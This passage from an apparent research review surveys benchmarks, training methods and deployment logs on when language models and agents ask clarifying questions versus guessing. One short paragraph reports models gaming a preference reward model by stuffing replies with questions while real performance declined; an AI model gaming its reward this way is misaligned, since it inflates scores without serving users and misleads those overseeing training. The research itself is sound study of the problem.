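Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, also found that models did not ask questions when information was missing from planning problems. They created 500 problems in which a person had several goals and withheld between one and five of those goals from the model. The model also received the plan the person had in mind, which contained clues to the missing goals. None of the four models in this experiment, which included Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, asked anything. The prompt weakens this evidence because it told the models to list the person's goals,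 and a question would not have followed that instruction. When the researchers told the models to ask and passed on the answers to their questions, the models identified the goals much better in some types of problem.

### Preferences that leave the matter undecided

Models also tend to answer when a person's stated preferences don't determine the answer. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to water. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have coffee and water or tea and juice. Someone who mainly wants coffee would choose the first pair, while someone who dislikes water would choose the second.

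Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-oss-120B questions that the information provided did not decide. All four models almost always chose the bundle that contained the single best item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. Only a few responses stated this rule as an assumption. Counting answers as correct if they stated their assumption hardly changed the gap in accuracy between decided and undecided questions.

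The models were better at noticing that an item was missing from someone's ranking than at working out that a seemingly complete ranking didn't settle the question. In the second case, nothing visibly marks the gap, so the model has to infer that information is missing.

In at least some tasks, models admitted more often that they couldn't answer when "if known" was added to the end of the question or "there is not enough information to decide" was offered as an option. But in one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that option when the preferences were enough to decide. A test that includes such an option therefore partly measures how the model responds to the option itself.

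When asking is an explicit option, recent models make the opposite mistake and ask unnecessary questions. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 decisions about matters such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. The model had to act, ask about a preference, ask about the group's objective, or propose relaxing a constraint that made the request impossible. In half the cases, some information was missing but didn't affect the best choice. For example, a group may not have said which of two apartments it prefers, but if a third is best either way, there is no reason to ask.

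GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 93% of the time. It erred on about 14% of the cases in which it should have acted, and these made up 303 of its 321 errors. It missed fewer than 1% of the cases that needed a question or a relaxed constraint. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on cases in which it should have acted. These two models are the newest in any of the tests described here. They seem good at recognising a gap but less good at recognising when a gap makes no difference.

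Li and colleagues built 540 pairs of problems that looked alike but called for different decisions. GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 77% of the pairs. When the researchers spelled out what each type of response had to contain, without adding any facts about the problems, the figure rose to 98%. So a low score on deciding when to ask can partly reflect unclear instructions about how to reply.

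### Agents that can interrupt the user

A needless question from a chatbot wastes a few seconds, but an agent that works alone for an hour may keep its user waiting if it stops to ask, or spend the hour on the wrong task if it doesn't. *LHAW* measures this trade-off with 285 tasks with missing information, drawn from three existing sets: using online tools, doing office work in a simulated software company, and repairing code.

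A language model creates each test by dividing a complete task into separate pieces of information and deleting one or two. The researchers then run agents on the incomplete task several times to see whether the deletion matters. If every attempt fails, the missing information is critical. If some succeed and others don't, the task is divergent, and if the agents reliably work out the missing information, the deletion is harmless. The collection has 121 critical tasks, 94 divergent ones and 70 with harmless deletions. Running agents is a better check than asking a language model to judge what is important, since a task can look incomplete even when the missing file name is visible in the folder.

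Agents could use a tool to ask a simulated user questions. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did so. Another language model reviewed the runs with at least one question and marked those in which the agent asked unnecessary questions and those in which it should have asked more.

| Model | Asked, online tools | Asked, office work | Asked, code | Over-asked | Under-asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
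| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

The last column understates under-asking for models that ask fewer questions, because it leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question about the code tasks, so none of its runs on those tasks could count as under-asking.

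Models often completed more tasks when they could ask for the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete every online-tool task in its original form within three attempts. With information missing, it completed 47% without a user to question and 78% with one. On the code tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked, stayed at 79%. GPT-5.2 gained less per question than most of the other models on online tools and office work, as one would expect, because it asks in nearly every run.

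The same agent asks more or fewer questions depending on how the prompt describes the user. In 300 runs on the online-tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions under the ordinary prompt, and asking raised its progress by an average of 23.3 percentage points. When the prompt described a user who was sitting and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and the average gain rose to 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124, and the gain fell to 16.7 points. The 80 extra questions for the waiting user therefore contributed little, but many of the 62 questions it did not ask the executive would have been useful.

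*LHAW* also compares ways of removing information. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than deleting it, because the agent treated its guess about which file the user meant as certain. When the detail was deleted, the agent was sometimes more likely to detect that it had to ask. The comparison used only one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### The software around the model

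An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads and carries out its actions. AM-Bench (October 2026) tests combinations of models and harnesses. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every pairing of five models and four harnesses, 20,160 runs in total. The models were GLM-5.3 and two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6.

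On incomplete tasks, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs. In the other three harnesses, Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw, the same five models asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did, although this is mainly due to NullClaw. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw also had opposite effects on two models' success rates, raising the larger DeepSeek model's by 8.6 percentage points and lowering the larger GPT model's by 8.1. A figure such as "GPT-5.2 asks in 97% of runs" therefore describes a model in a particular harness with a particular tool for asking.

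The results depended more on which information was missing than on either of the other two factors. In the table, an agent succeeds if it finishes the task and respects every constraint in the complete version.

| What is wrong with the request | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
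| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced its result with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the request was complete. This assumes that an answer would supply everything that was missing, which is generous to an agent that asked about only one detail.

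When the request left out the goal, agents often got stuck, and many asked. If it left out a constraint, they finished as many tasks as ever, but broke the constraint whenever they didn't ask about it. Those runs all failed, so the estimated 3.2% success rate comes entirely from runs in which the agent asked. Complete requests succeed about 76% of the time, so if the tasks with a missing constraint were of average difficulty, agents must have asked in roughly 4% of those runs.

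This is the closest any of these tests comes to a missing feature. Like the robot that doesn't know about the house rule on liquids and electronics, the agent meets no obstacle that would be a sign of a problem. An agent perhaps can't be expected to guess a rule that nobody mentioned, and a human assistant would break some of these rules too. But a question would help most when a rule is missing, because the agent can do everything else the task requires.

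### Shoppers who learn what they want

In all these tests, the simulated user knows the answer to every relevant question. Saracay and colleagues argue that this favours the wrong behaviour, because the best strategy with such a user is to ask as many questions as possible. In June 2026, they published a shopping test in which the user starts with only some of the preferences and learns others during the conversation.

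Each product category has 100 simulated shoppers, each with a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings. A clothes shopper starts with preferences about four of the item's roughly 37 listed features. The agent has up to five turns to talk to the shopper. Depending on the feature, the shopper needs a question, an example or an explanation to form a preference. The agent then recommends five items, and the shopper chooses one using only the preferences formed so far.

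| Model | Share of preferences formed: clothes | Films | Books | Shopper chose the target, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 48% | 21% | 19% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 28% | 24% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 19% | 18% | 33% |

No model drew out more than 54% of the shopper's preferences. The agents could search well enough when they knew what the shopper wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94% of the time on average across the three categories when the initial request included every preference, compared with 28% when it had to help the shopper work them out. GPT-5.2 scored 57% when it could obtain every preference by asking, and 28% when drawing out some of them required examples or explanations.

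Part of the difficulty came from how the agents talked. None of them volunteered an explanation of a technical feature, even though the prompt described when explanations would help. They showed many examples but mostly repeated what the shopper had already asked for. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of clothes with complete ones, the share of preferences formed rose from 54% to 73%. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations.

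To check their account of shoppers, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to state a preference about each of ten features. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. This is good evidence that a clarifying question is sometimes not enough. It doesn't show that the preferences would last, because the study counted any answer.

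The 54% should also be read with caution, because the test treats the shopper as having a preference about every feature that applies to the target item, or about 88 features for a film. Few people care about that many, so even a good conversation wouldn't approach 100%. The researchers also inferred from purchase histories which features needed an example or an explanation, and the results are sometimes odd. For instance, all 100 simulated readers are treated as needing an explanation to judge the author's name. The drop in success when shoppers start with partial preferences is therefore more persuasive than the exact percentage of preferences formed.

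### How simulated users differ from people

Real users are less helpful than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them in customer-service conversations. About 15% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing the customer. A model built to imitate users included nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did. The simulated customers were also more polite and changed their approach more often. The paper concludes that such simulations give agents an "easy mode" and may overstate how well agents would do with people.

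A simulated user can also know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares users' messages in real chatbot conversations with the messages a simulator writes at the same points. Real users objected more when the assistant challenged an opinion they had stated. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour much less and tended to repeat its request. It objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Other simulators, including two based on Claude, were closer to real users, and an instruction limiting what the simulator knew also helped. In a test of clarifying questions, a simulator that knows too much could give a precise answer where a person would say they didn't know.

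*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests coding assistants with a simulated user designed to behave more like a real one. This user answers from a detailed list of requirements but takes on a personality drawn from records of real coding sessions. One personality makes vague requests, and another changes its mind. Zhang and colleagues kept their simulated user cooperative and say their results are probably an upper limit on how well a model would do with people who give partial answers or refuse to elaborate. In the logic and maths parts of MT-InfoSeek, a program returns the value of whatever the model asked about, so those results measure reasoning about missing facts but not how well the model gets them from a person.

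### Questions the designer did not plan for

Researchers can score a question only against the information they withheld. In four of the five MT-InfoSeek subjects, the model chooses from a fixed set of variables, so someone has already named everything it could ask about. Huang and colleagues leave missing rules and unknown constraints to future work. In *LHAW*, the simulated user answers questions about the deleted information and tells the agent to use its judgement about everything else. If an agent asks about a real problem that the designers overlooked, it gets no help and may be marked down for asking too many questions.

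The robot that measured only path length needed to ask an open question such as "Does anything else matter to you?", but VagueBench gives little credit for such questions. Its simulated user reveals a detail only if the question matches it. In one example from its rules, someone wants a restaurant for a business dinner and also has a budget, an area and a private room in mind. If the model asks, "any requirements for your meal?", the simulated user mentions only the business dinner. A real person might well list all four. The rule makes scoring consistent, but it favours a model that works through a standard list of topics over one that invites the user to raise something the model hasn't accounted for.

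## Training experiments: teaching language models to ask

No off-the-shelf model asked about more than 11% of VagueBench's vague requests. One likely cause is that developers train models on judgements of single replies, and a reply that asks a question doesn't complete the user's task. Several research groups have changed how training scores questions, and most of the resulting models ask far more often. It is less clear whether these models notice missing information in general or have only learned to ask about the kinds of detail that researchers removed during training.

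### Why a guess earns more than a question

Suppose a user tells a model to order a coffee for Anna but doesn't say how she takes it. Of the users who send this request, 60% want milk and 40% want it black. A rater gives one point for the right order and none for the wrong one. A question also gets no points, because it doesn't order anything. A model that always guesses milk earns 0.6 points on average, so training pushes it towards guessing. Guessing milk would still score higher than asking if the rater gave half a point for a sensible question.

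The result changes if the score counts what happens next. Suppose the model gets the order right 95% of the time after the user answers, and that a question costs the user 0.1 points' worth of time:

| | 60% want milk | 90% want milk |
|---|---|---|
| Guess milk | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Ask, scored on that reply alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, scored after the next reply | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, minus the cost of asking | 0.85 | 0.85 |

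The model should ask when an answer would raise its chance of success by more than the deduction for asking. An answer raises that chance by 0.35 in the first column and 0.05 in the second, so the model should ask in the first case and guess in the second. The deduction also affects how models compare. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 identified a fair share of users' intentions but scored poorly after deductions for asking and other penalties.

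In the experiments below, the score comes from a simulated user or a stored answer that contains the missing fact, so the model doesn't need to calculate a question's value itself. Training can therefore reward a question whose value the model could not have estimated. A robot that ranks questions by information gain has no outside score, because it calculates their value within its own hypothesis space.

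*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this account. It compares two replies to a request for code that splits a text file into words. The first reply supplies code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The second asks about the user's preferences. A language model used as a judge rated the first reply as more helpful. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the first was wrong and the second contained no finished solution. Only a score that included simulated later turns was clearly higher for the second reply.

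Rewards for single replies can also encourage too many questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models that raised their scores by asking several questions in one reply. Their results on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The same thing happened when training covered whole conversations, so a longer horizon doesn't help if the reward model gives higher scores for questions whether or not they are useful.

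### Keeping the conversations that worked

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used one of the simplest ways to give questions credit. Their tasks were everyday requests, such as asking for a good book, each paired with an invented person who had a job, a history and tastes. Training repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4, which can read the description of the person, writes an ideal response to the request.
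2. The model in training, which can't read the description, holds ten conversations of up to three questions with another model playing that person.
3. The researchers keep the conversation after which the original model gives the ideal response the highest probability.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the questions in that conversation and on a response written after it.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses better than the original's on 72% of new tasks. When other models played the user, the highest rates were 65% and 62%, so part of the skill was specific to the simulated user in training.

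When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses, it invented personal details, because those responses contained facts that had not come up in the conversation. When the original model wrote the responses using the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, falling to 50% after the third round. Much of the 72% win rate therefore came from using the answers better, and comparatively little from better questions alone.

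STaR-GATE does not address when to ask, because the researchers fixed the number of questions in each conversation and every task had a hidden persona to ask about.

### Looking one turn ahead, then several

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also trained models to choose between asking and answering. They used short factual questions for which different people had given different correct answers. Suppose four people ask about "football" and mean different sports. If a direct answer would satisfy two of them and a clarifying question would lead to the right answer for three, direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the clarifying question. If both would satisfy the same number of people, the model is trained to prefer the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

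For comparison, they ranked questions with an existing reward model built from 3.8 million judgements of single replies. This helped one of three models and made little difference to the other two, while ranking questions by their simulated outcomes improved all three. The result supports the idea that a scorer that sees only the question can't judge it well.

The models that always asked clarifying questions also did better on unambiguous questions. With Llama 2, the score for those rose from about 25 to 38 out of 100. That is surprising if the clarifying questions only resolved ambiguity. A likely explanation is that the simulated user knew the right answer and gave hints. The researchers discarded replies containing the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating it.

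Llama 2's choices about whether to ask matched people's labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when its answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%). So it had learned something about when it was likely to succeed, but almost nothing about which questions people found ambiguous. A separate classifier, trained only to decide when to ask, matched people's labels 59.0% of the time but led to slightly worse answers.

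Wu and colleagues look further ahead. Their method, CollabLLM, simulates several continuations of a conversation after each possible reply and averages their scores:

score = success at the task + how engaging a judge finds the conversation − a cost for its length

Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the computation required. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on writing, coding and mathematics. Its success rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0% in coding and from 11.0% to 16.5% in mathematics. The original model, when instructed to ask questions, reached 11.0% in coding and 12.5% in mathematics.

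Another test, with 201 people writing documents, compared the trained model with the original model and one instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the model instructed to ask, and one participant complained that it repeated the same questions. These results are more convincing than the simulated ones, but the trained model also made suggestions and helped people focus, so the improvement can't all be attributed to its questions.

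### Credit for each question

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which questions contributed to it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) scores each turn using values set by hand: −2.0 for answering too early, −0.8 for a question that targets none of the listed missing items, and up to 1.0 for one that covers all of them.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, calculate the credit for each question instead. They delete the user's reply from the conversation and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes. If the reply "2019" raises that probability from 40% to 80%, the question earns a score based on ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. This rewards good questions but doesn't teach the model when to ask, so they add a bonus or penalty based on labels of which requests are ambiguous. Their larger model then asked about 87.3% of ambiguous questions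 on financial tables and 26.0% of clear ones. Without the bonus or penalty, it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous ones, so its ability to tell when to ask depended heavily on requests having been labeled in advance.

Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, also developed DialogGRPO, a method that works out the value of questions before training begins. It builds a graph in which each point represents the facts the model has obtained so far. At each point, a stronger language model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Two conversations that obtain the same facts in different orders reach the same point, so the method needs to explore what follows only once.

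Each question earns credit for the facts it obtains and for how well the conversations that follow it turn out. Suppose "Sort out a coffee for Anna" leaves out her room and whether she wants a lid. With made-up settings, a final answer that uses both facts is worth 1 point, each fact obtained earns 0.1, and each further turn costs 0.05:

| Question | What follows | New facts | Total | Weight in training |
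|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which room is she in, and does she want a lid?" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 3.5 |
| "Which room is she in?" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| "What is Anna's job?" | 0.925 | 0 | 0.925 | 0.3 |

The useless question's total is the average of what follows the other two, minus a penalty for the wasted turn. To calculate the weights, the method subtracts the group's average from each total, divides by the group's standard deviation and takes the exponential. The model then learns to produce each question in proportion to its weight. Training never shows the model the missing facts or requires a simulated user.

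The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B on 250 requests that were not in the training set. Fine-tuning here means training the model to copy the best paths through the graph.

| | Asks: complete | Asks: intent-vague | Asks: fully vague | Answer score: complete | Intent-vague | Fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
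| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Training taught the model to tell these complete requests from vague ones, which an instruction to ask had not done. Most of the change came from fine-tuning, and weighting the questions added about six percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute how rarely the model questions complete requests to DialogGRPO's comparisons within each group. That explanation is doubtful, because subtracting the group's average gives equally useless questions the same weights as equally useful ones. Fine-tuning without those comparisons also kept the rate low.

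The answer score, which measures how well an answer covers what the user wanted, rose by 0.16 on complete requests. The model rarely asked anything on those requests, so training also improved how it writes answers. The rise on intent-vague requests was no larger, at 0.15, so it is no evidence that the questions helped. The rise of 0.29 on fully vague requests is large enough to suggest that they did.

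Removing the credit for later turns lowered the answer scores to 0.58 and 0.60 on the two kinds of vague request. Removing the immediate credit hardly affected the score on fully vague requests, but the model got fewer facts from each question. Training did not reduce the model's performance on six tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

### Learning which missing facts matter

VagueBench counts every missing fact equally, but in programming some matter much more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured these differences before training CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks users questions about software bugs. They sorted the contents of bug reports into six categories, such as error messages and software versions, and had GPT-5 remove one to three categories from each report. A separate coding agent then tried to fix the bugs. Its success rate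 fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 shortened reports.

The study divided the loss among the categories using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each item adds in every possible order. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with no extra facts, 35% with the error message, 25% with the software version and 45% with both. The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5 points. The version's value is 7.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 25-point gain.

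Error information ranked as the most valuable, with about a third of the total weight, followed by guidance on how to write the fix (18%) and version details (16%). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people omit most often is not the most valuable, but their figures conflict. They report in the text that 65% of vague reports lack the expected behaviour, while their table lists the same 65% under error information. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable category and the one most often missing.

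CLARITI's training reward gives equal weight to four criteria for a set of questions: the report doesn't already answer them, they are specific to the bug, a user could answer them, and they concern valuable categories. A question counts as answerable if the original report contains the answer. A set that fails one criterion gets no credit for the later ones, which stops the model from earning easy points with questions the report already answers.

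The researchers tested it on 250 reports from software projects that were not in the training data:

| Who asks the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It fixed only three more of the 250 reported bugs, so the main result is the reduction in questions. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

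Fine-tuning without the four-part reward reached only 24.2%. Leaving out just the reward for answerable questions gave 24.4%, and leaving out just the reward for valuable categories gave 32.0%. These drops suggest that the model needed both rewards, although answerability alone can't explain success. The model fine-tuned without the four-part reward asked a larger share of answerable questions than any other model in the first table or this comparison, except the version without the reward for valuable categories. It still fixed few bugs, perhaps because it asked only 1.5 questions on average.

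CLARITI had a list of priorities that someone else had worked out. It was worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps when this required a deep understanding of the code. In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. But the researchers didn't test how often CLARITI would question users whose reports were already complete.

### A general ability or a learned habit?

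If training teaches a model to notice gaps, the model should still tell incomplete requests from complete ones when the requests come from a different source than its training data. Results can be compared across three datasets. PACIFIC contains questions about financial tables, Abg-CoQA contains questions about passages, and AmbigQA contains short factual questions.

| Model | Test | Seen this kind of data in training? | Asks when it should | Asks when it shouldn't |
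|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogGRPO, Qwen | VagueBench | Yes | 88–91% | 5% |
| Li, Wu and Meng's model | PACIFIC | Yes | 87% | 26% |
| CollabLLM | Abg-CoQA | No | 53% | 28% |
| Llama before that training | Abg-CoQA | No | 16% | 10% |
| DialogGRPO, Qwen | AmbigQA | No | 16% | about 10% |
| DialogGRPO, Gemma | AmbigQA | No | 34% | about 25% |

The last two figures in the final column are estimates. Zhang and colleagues report how often each model asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and a combined score that also depends on how many of its requests were justified. These imply that 68% of Qwen's requests and 64% of Gemma's concerned ambiguous questions. About 56% of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous by Zhang, Knox and Choi's count, so the same share of a model's requests would concern ambiguous questions if it asked at random. Before training, both models asked about only 1%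 of the ambiguous questions. Training made them ask much more often, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask.

CollabLLM transferred better. It was trained on coding, but it also became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones on Abg-CoQA, where the gap between how often it asked about each grew from 7 to 25 percentage points. However, it also began asking about more than a quarter of the clear questions. Its success didn't carry over to VagueBench, where the released CollabLLM model asked about only 3–4% of the vague requests, while the same Llama model trained with DialogGRPO asked about 77–82%. Each method did well on requests like those it had trained on.

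AmbigQA is a hard test for a model trained on requests with details deleted, because its questions have several readings and often look complete. MultiWOZ, where an assistant collects details for bookings, is closer to VagueBench. On MultiWOZ, DialogGRPO raised Qwen's success rate from 11.4% to 24.7%, but Gemma's only from 15.1% to 17.8%. This is reasonable evidence that, at least for Qwen, learning to ask for ordinary details transfers to new tasks.

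A model could also score well on familiar data by recognising how researchers made the requests vague. VagueBench replaces precise verbs with phrases such as "work on", and its fully vague requests are only about five to ten words long. A model could learn to ask a question when it sees these features, without identifying what is missing. The test requests were new, but the same procedure had made them vague. Zhang and colleagues could check this by training on requests that lack some kinds of detail, such as budgets and places, and testing on requests that lack a different kind.

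A model that reliably follows a rule for when to ask may still fail to ask about an unforeseen gap. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the task is to work out which object a person means. In over 99% of its decisions, one trained policy followed a single rule, which was to keep asking while more than one candidate remained. This works well if the right object is among the candidates, but if it isn't, the policy stops asking as soon as one wrong candidate is left.

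DialogGRPO's training may also discourage the open question that would help in such a case. It uses the same kind of simulated user as VagueBench, so asking "Does anything else matter to you?" would usually get no information and count as a wasted turn.

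## Evidence from real users and deployed assistants

Real users may not have an answer to an assistant's question, or may not want to stop and give one. The evidence here comes from logged requests and coding sessions, and from studies in which people answered a system's questions.

### How often real requests are incomplete

Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, also examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant. Over half lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked for clarification on fewer than 11% of those. If both figures held for ordinary use, assistants would guess at something important in at least 44% of all requests.

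The first figure is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues mention the survey only in their introduction and don't explain how they judged what was critical. The closest they come to a criterion is in their instructions to a language model for selecting complete requests for VagueBench. A request passed if a competent assistant could answer it well without asking anything. "Help me write an email" failed because it omits the recipient, subject and content. By that standard, a request can count as incomplete even if the user would have been happy with a rough draft to edit.

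The selection process also provides a rough check on the survey. The first filters removed 88% of about 100,000 logged queries, including greetings, unsafe content and queries that depended on earlier conversation. About half of the rest contained too little detail to use. This agrees with the survey, but the same team produced both figures, probably with similar standards. The filtering also shows that many real messages make sense only within a conversation, where the missing detail may already have come up.

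The 11% comes from running models on queries taken from the logs, not from an assistant in service. Full results are reported only for VagueBench. The highest rate there was also just under 11%, so the figure may come from its edited queries rather than from requests that users left incomplete. The original users never saw the models' replies, so nobody knows how many would have been satisfied with a guess.

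### When a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes the questions that Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, asked real users in 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. A summary of the study by the software company Cosmic says that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user.

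Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers. A simpler explanation for the increase is that a turn on a complex task contains more decisions. An agent that asked at random, at 2% of its decisions, would ask in about 8% of turns with four decisions and 17% of turns with nine. To rule this out, researchers would need to know whether the agent asked at the points where information was missing.

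The reasons for stopping are more informative. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
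| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common question, like a robot's comparison of two paths, covers only options the agent has already thought of. Requests for test results and credentials fill only the easiest kind of gap, where the agent knows which fact it needs. If the shares in the table also hold for the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2.1% of turns, and users interrupted with context or a correction in about 2.3%. So users volunteered information about as often as the agent asked them to clarify a request, although some of their corrections must have concerned plain mistakes.

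Interruptions are the closest thing in these logs to a record of questions the agent should have asked. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, perhaps because experienced users are better at noticing problems or attempt harder tasks. But interruptions include only the gaps that someone noticed while the agent was working. If the agent breaks a rule that nobody mentioned and the user finds out a week later, the log contains an ordinary finished turn. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions to look for such cases. The researchers could ask a sample of users afterwards whether the result contained a decision those users would have wanted to make themselves.

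### Five-minute interviews

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether questions bring out preferences that people don't think to describe. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: saying which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. In most groups, GPT-4 interviewed participants for up to five minutes by asking yes-or-no questions, asking open questions, or inventing examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some in the article task labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict their judgements on new cases.

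The score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions in all three tasks, though the groups were too small to establish the difference for the bread task. In the article task, open questions also did significantly better than labelling. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

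Participants also rated how much the questions raised issues they hadn't considered. Ratings were higher for the bread and email tasks, which have many odd cases, than for the article task. People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

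That person could not have warned the system about the gap, because they didn't know it was there. GPT-4 could help because it had information about kinds of email address that the person hadn't mentioned. It also used the answers as text, so it could consider something new without needing a feature for it, unlike the robot that measured only path length. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 noticed anything was missing. Its instructions were to keep asking about new aspects of the task, and it did so until the time ran out.

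Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews changed people's preferences. For each test case, the share of people who said yes was similar with and without an interview. The interviews therefore probably didn't cause a large shift in one direction, but this comparison can't rule out that they pushed some people toward yes and others toward no.

### What it means when people leave something out

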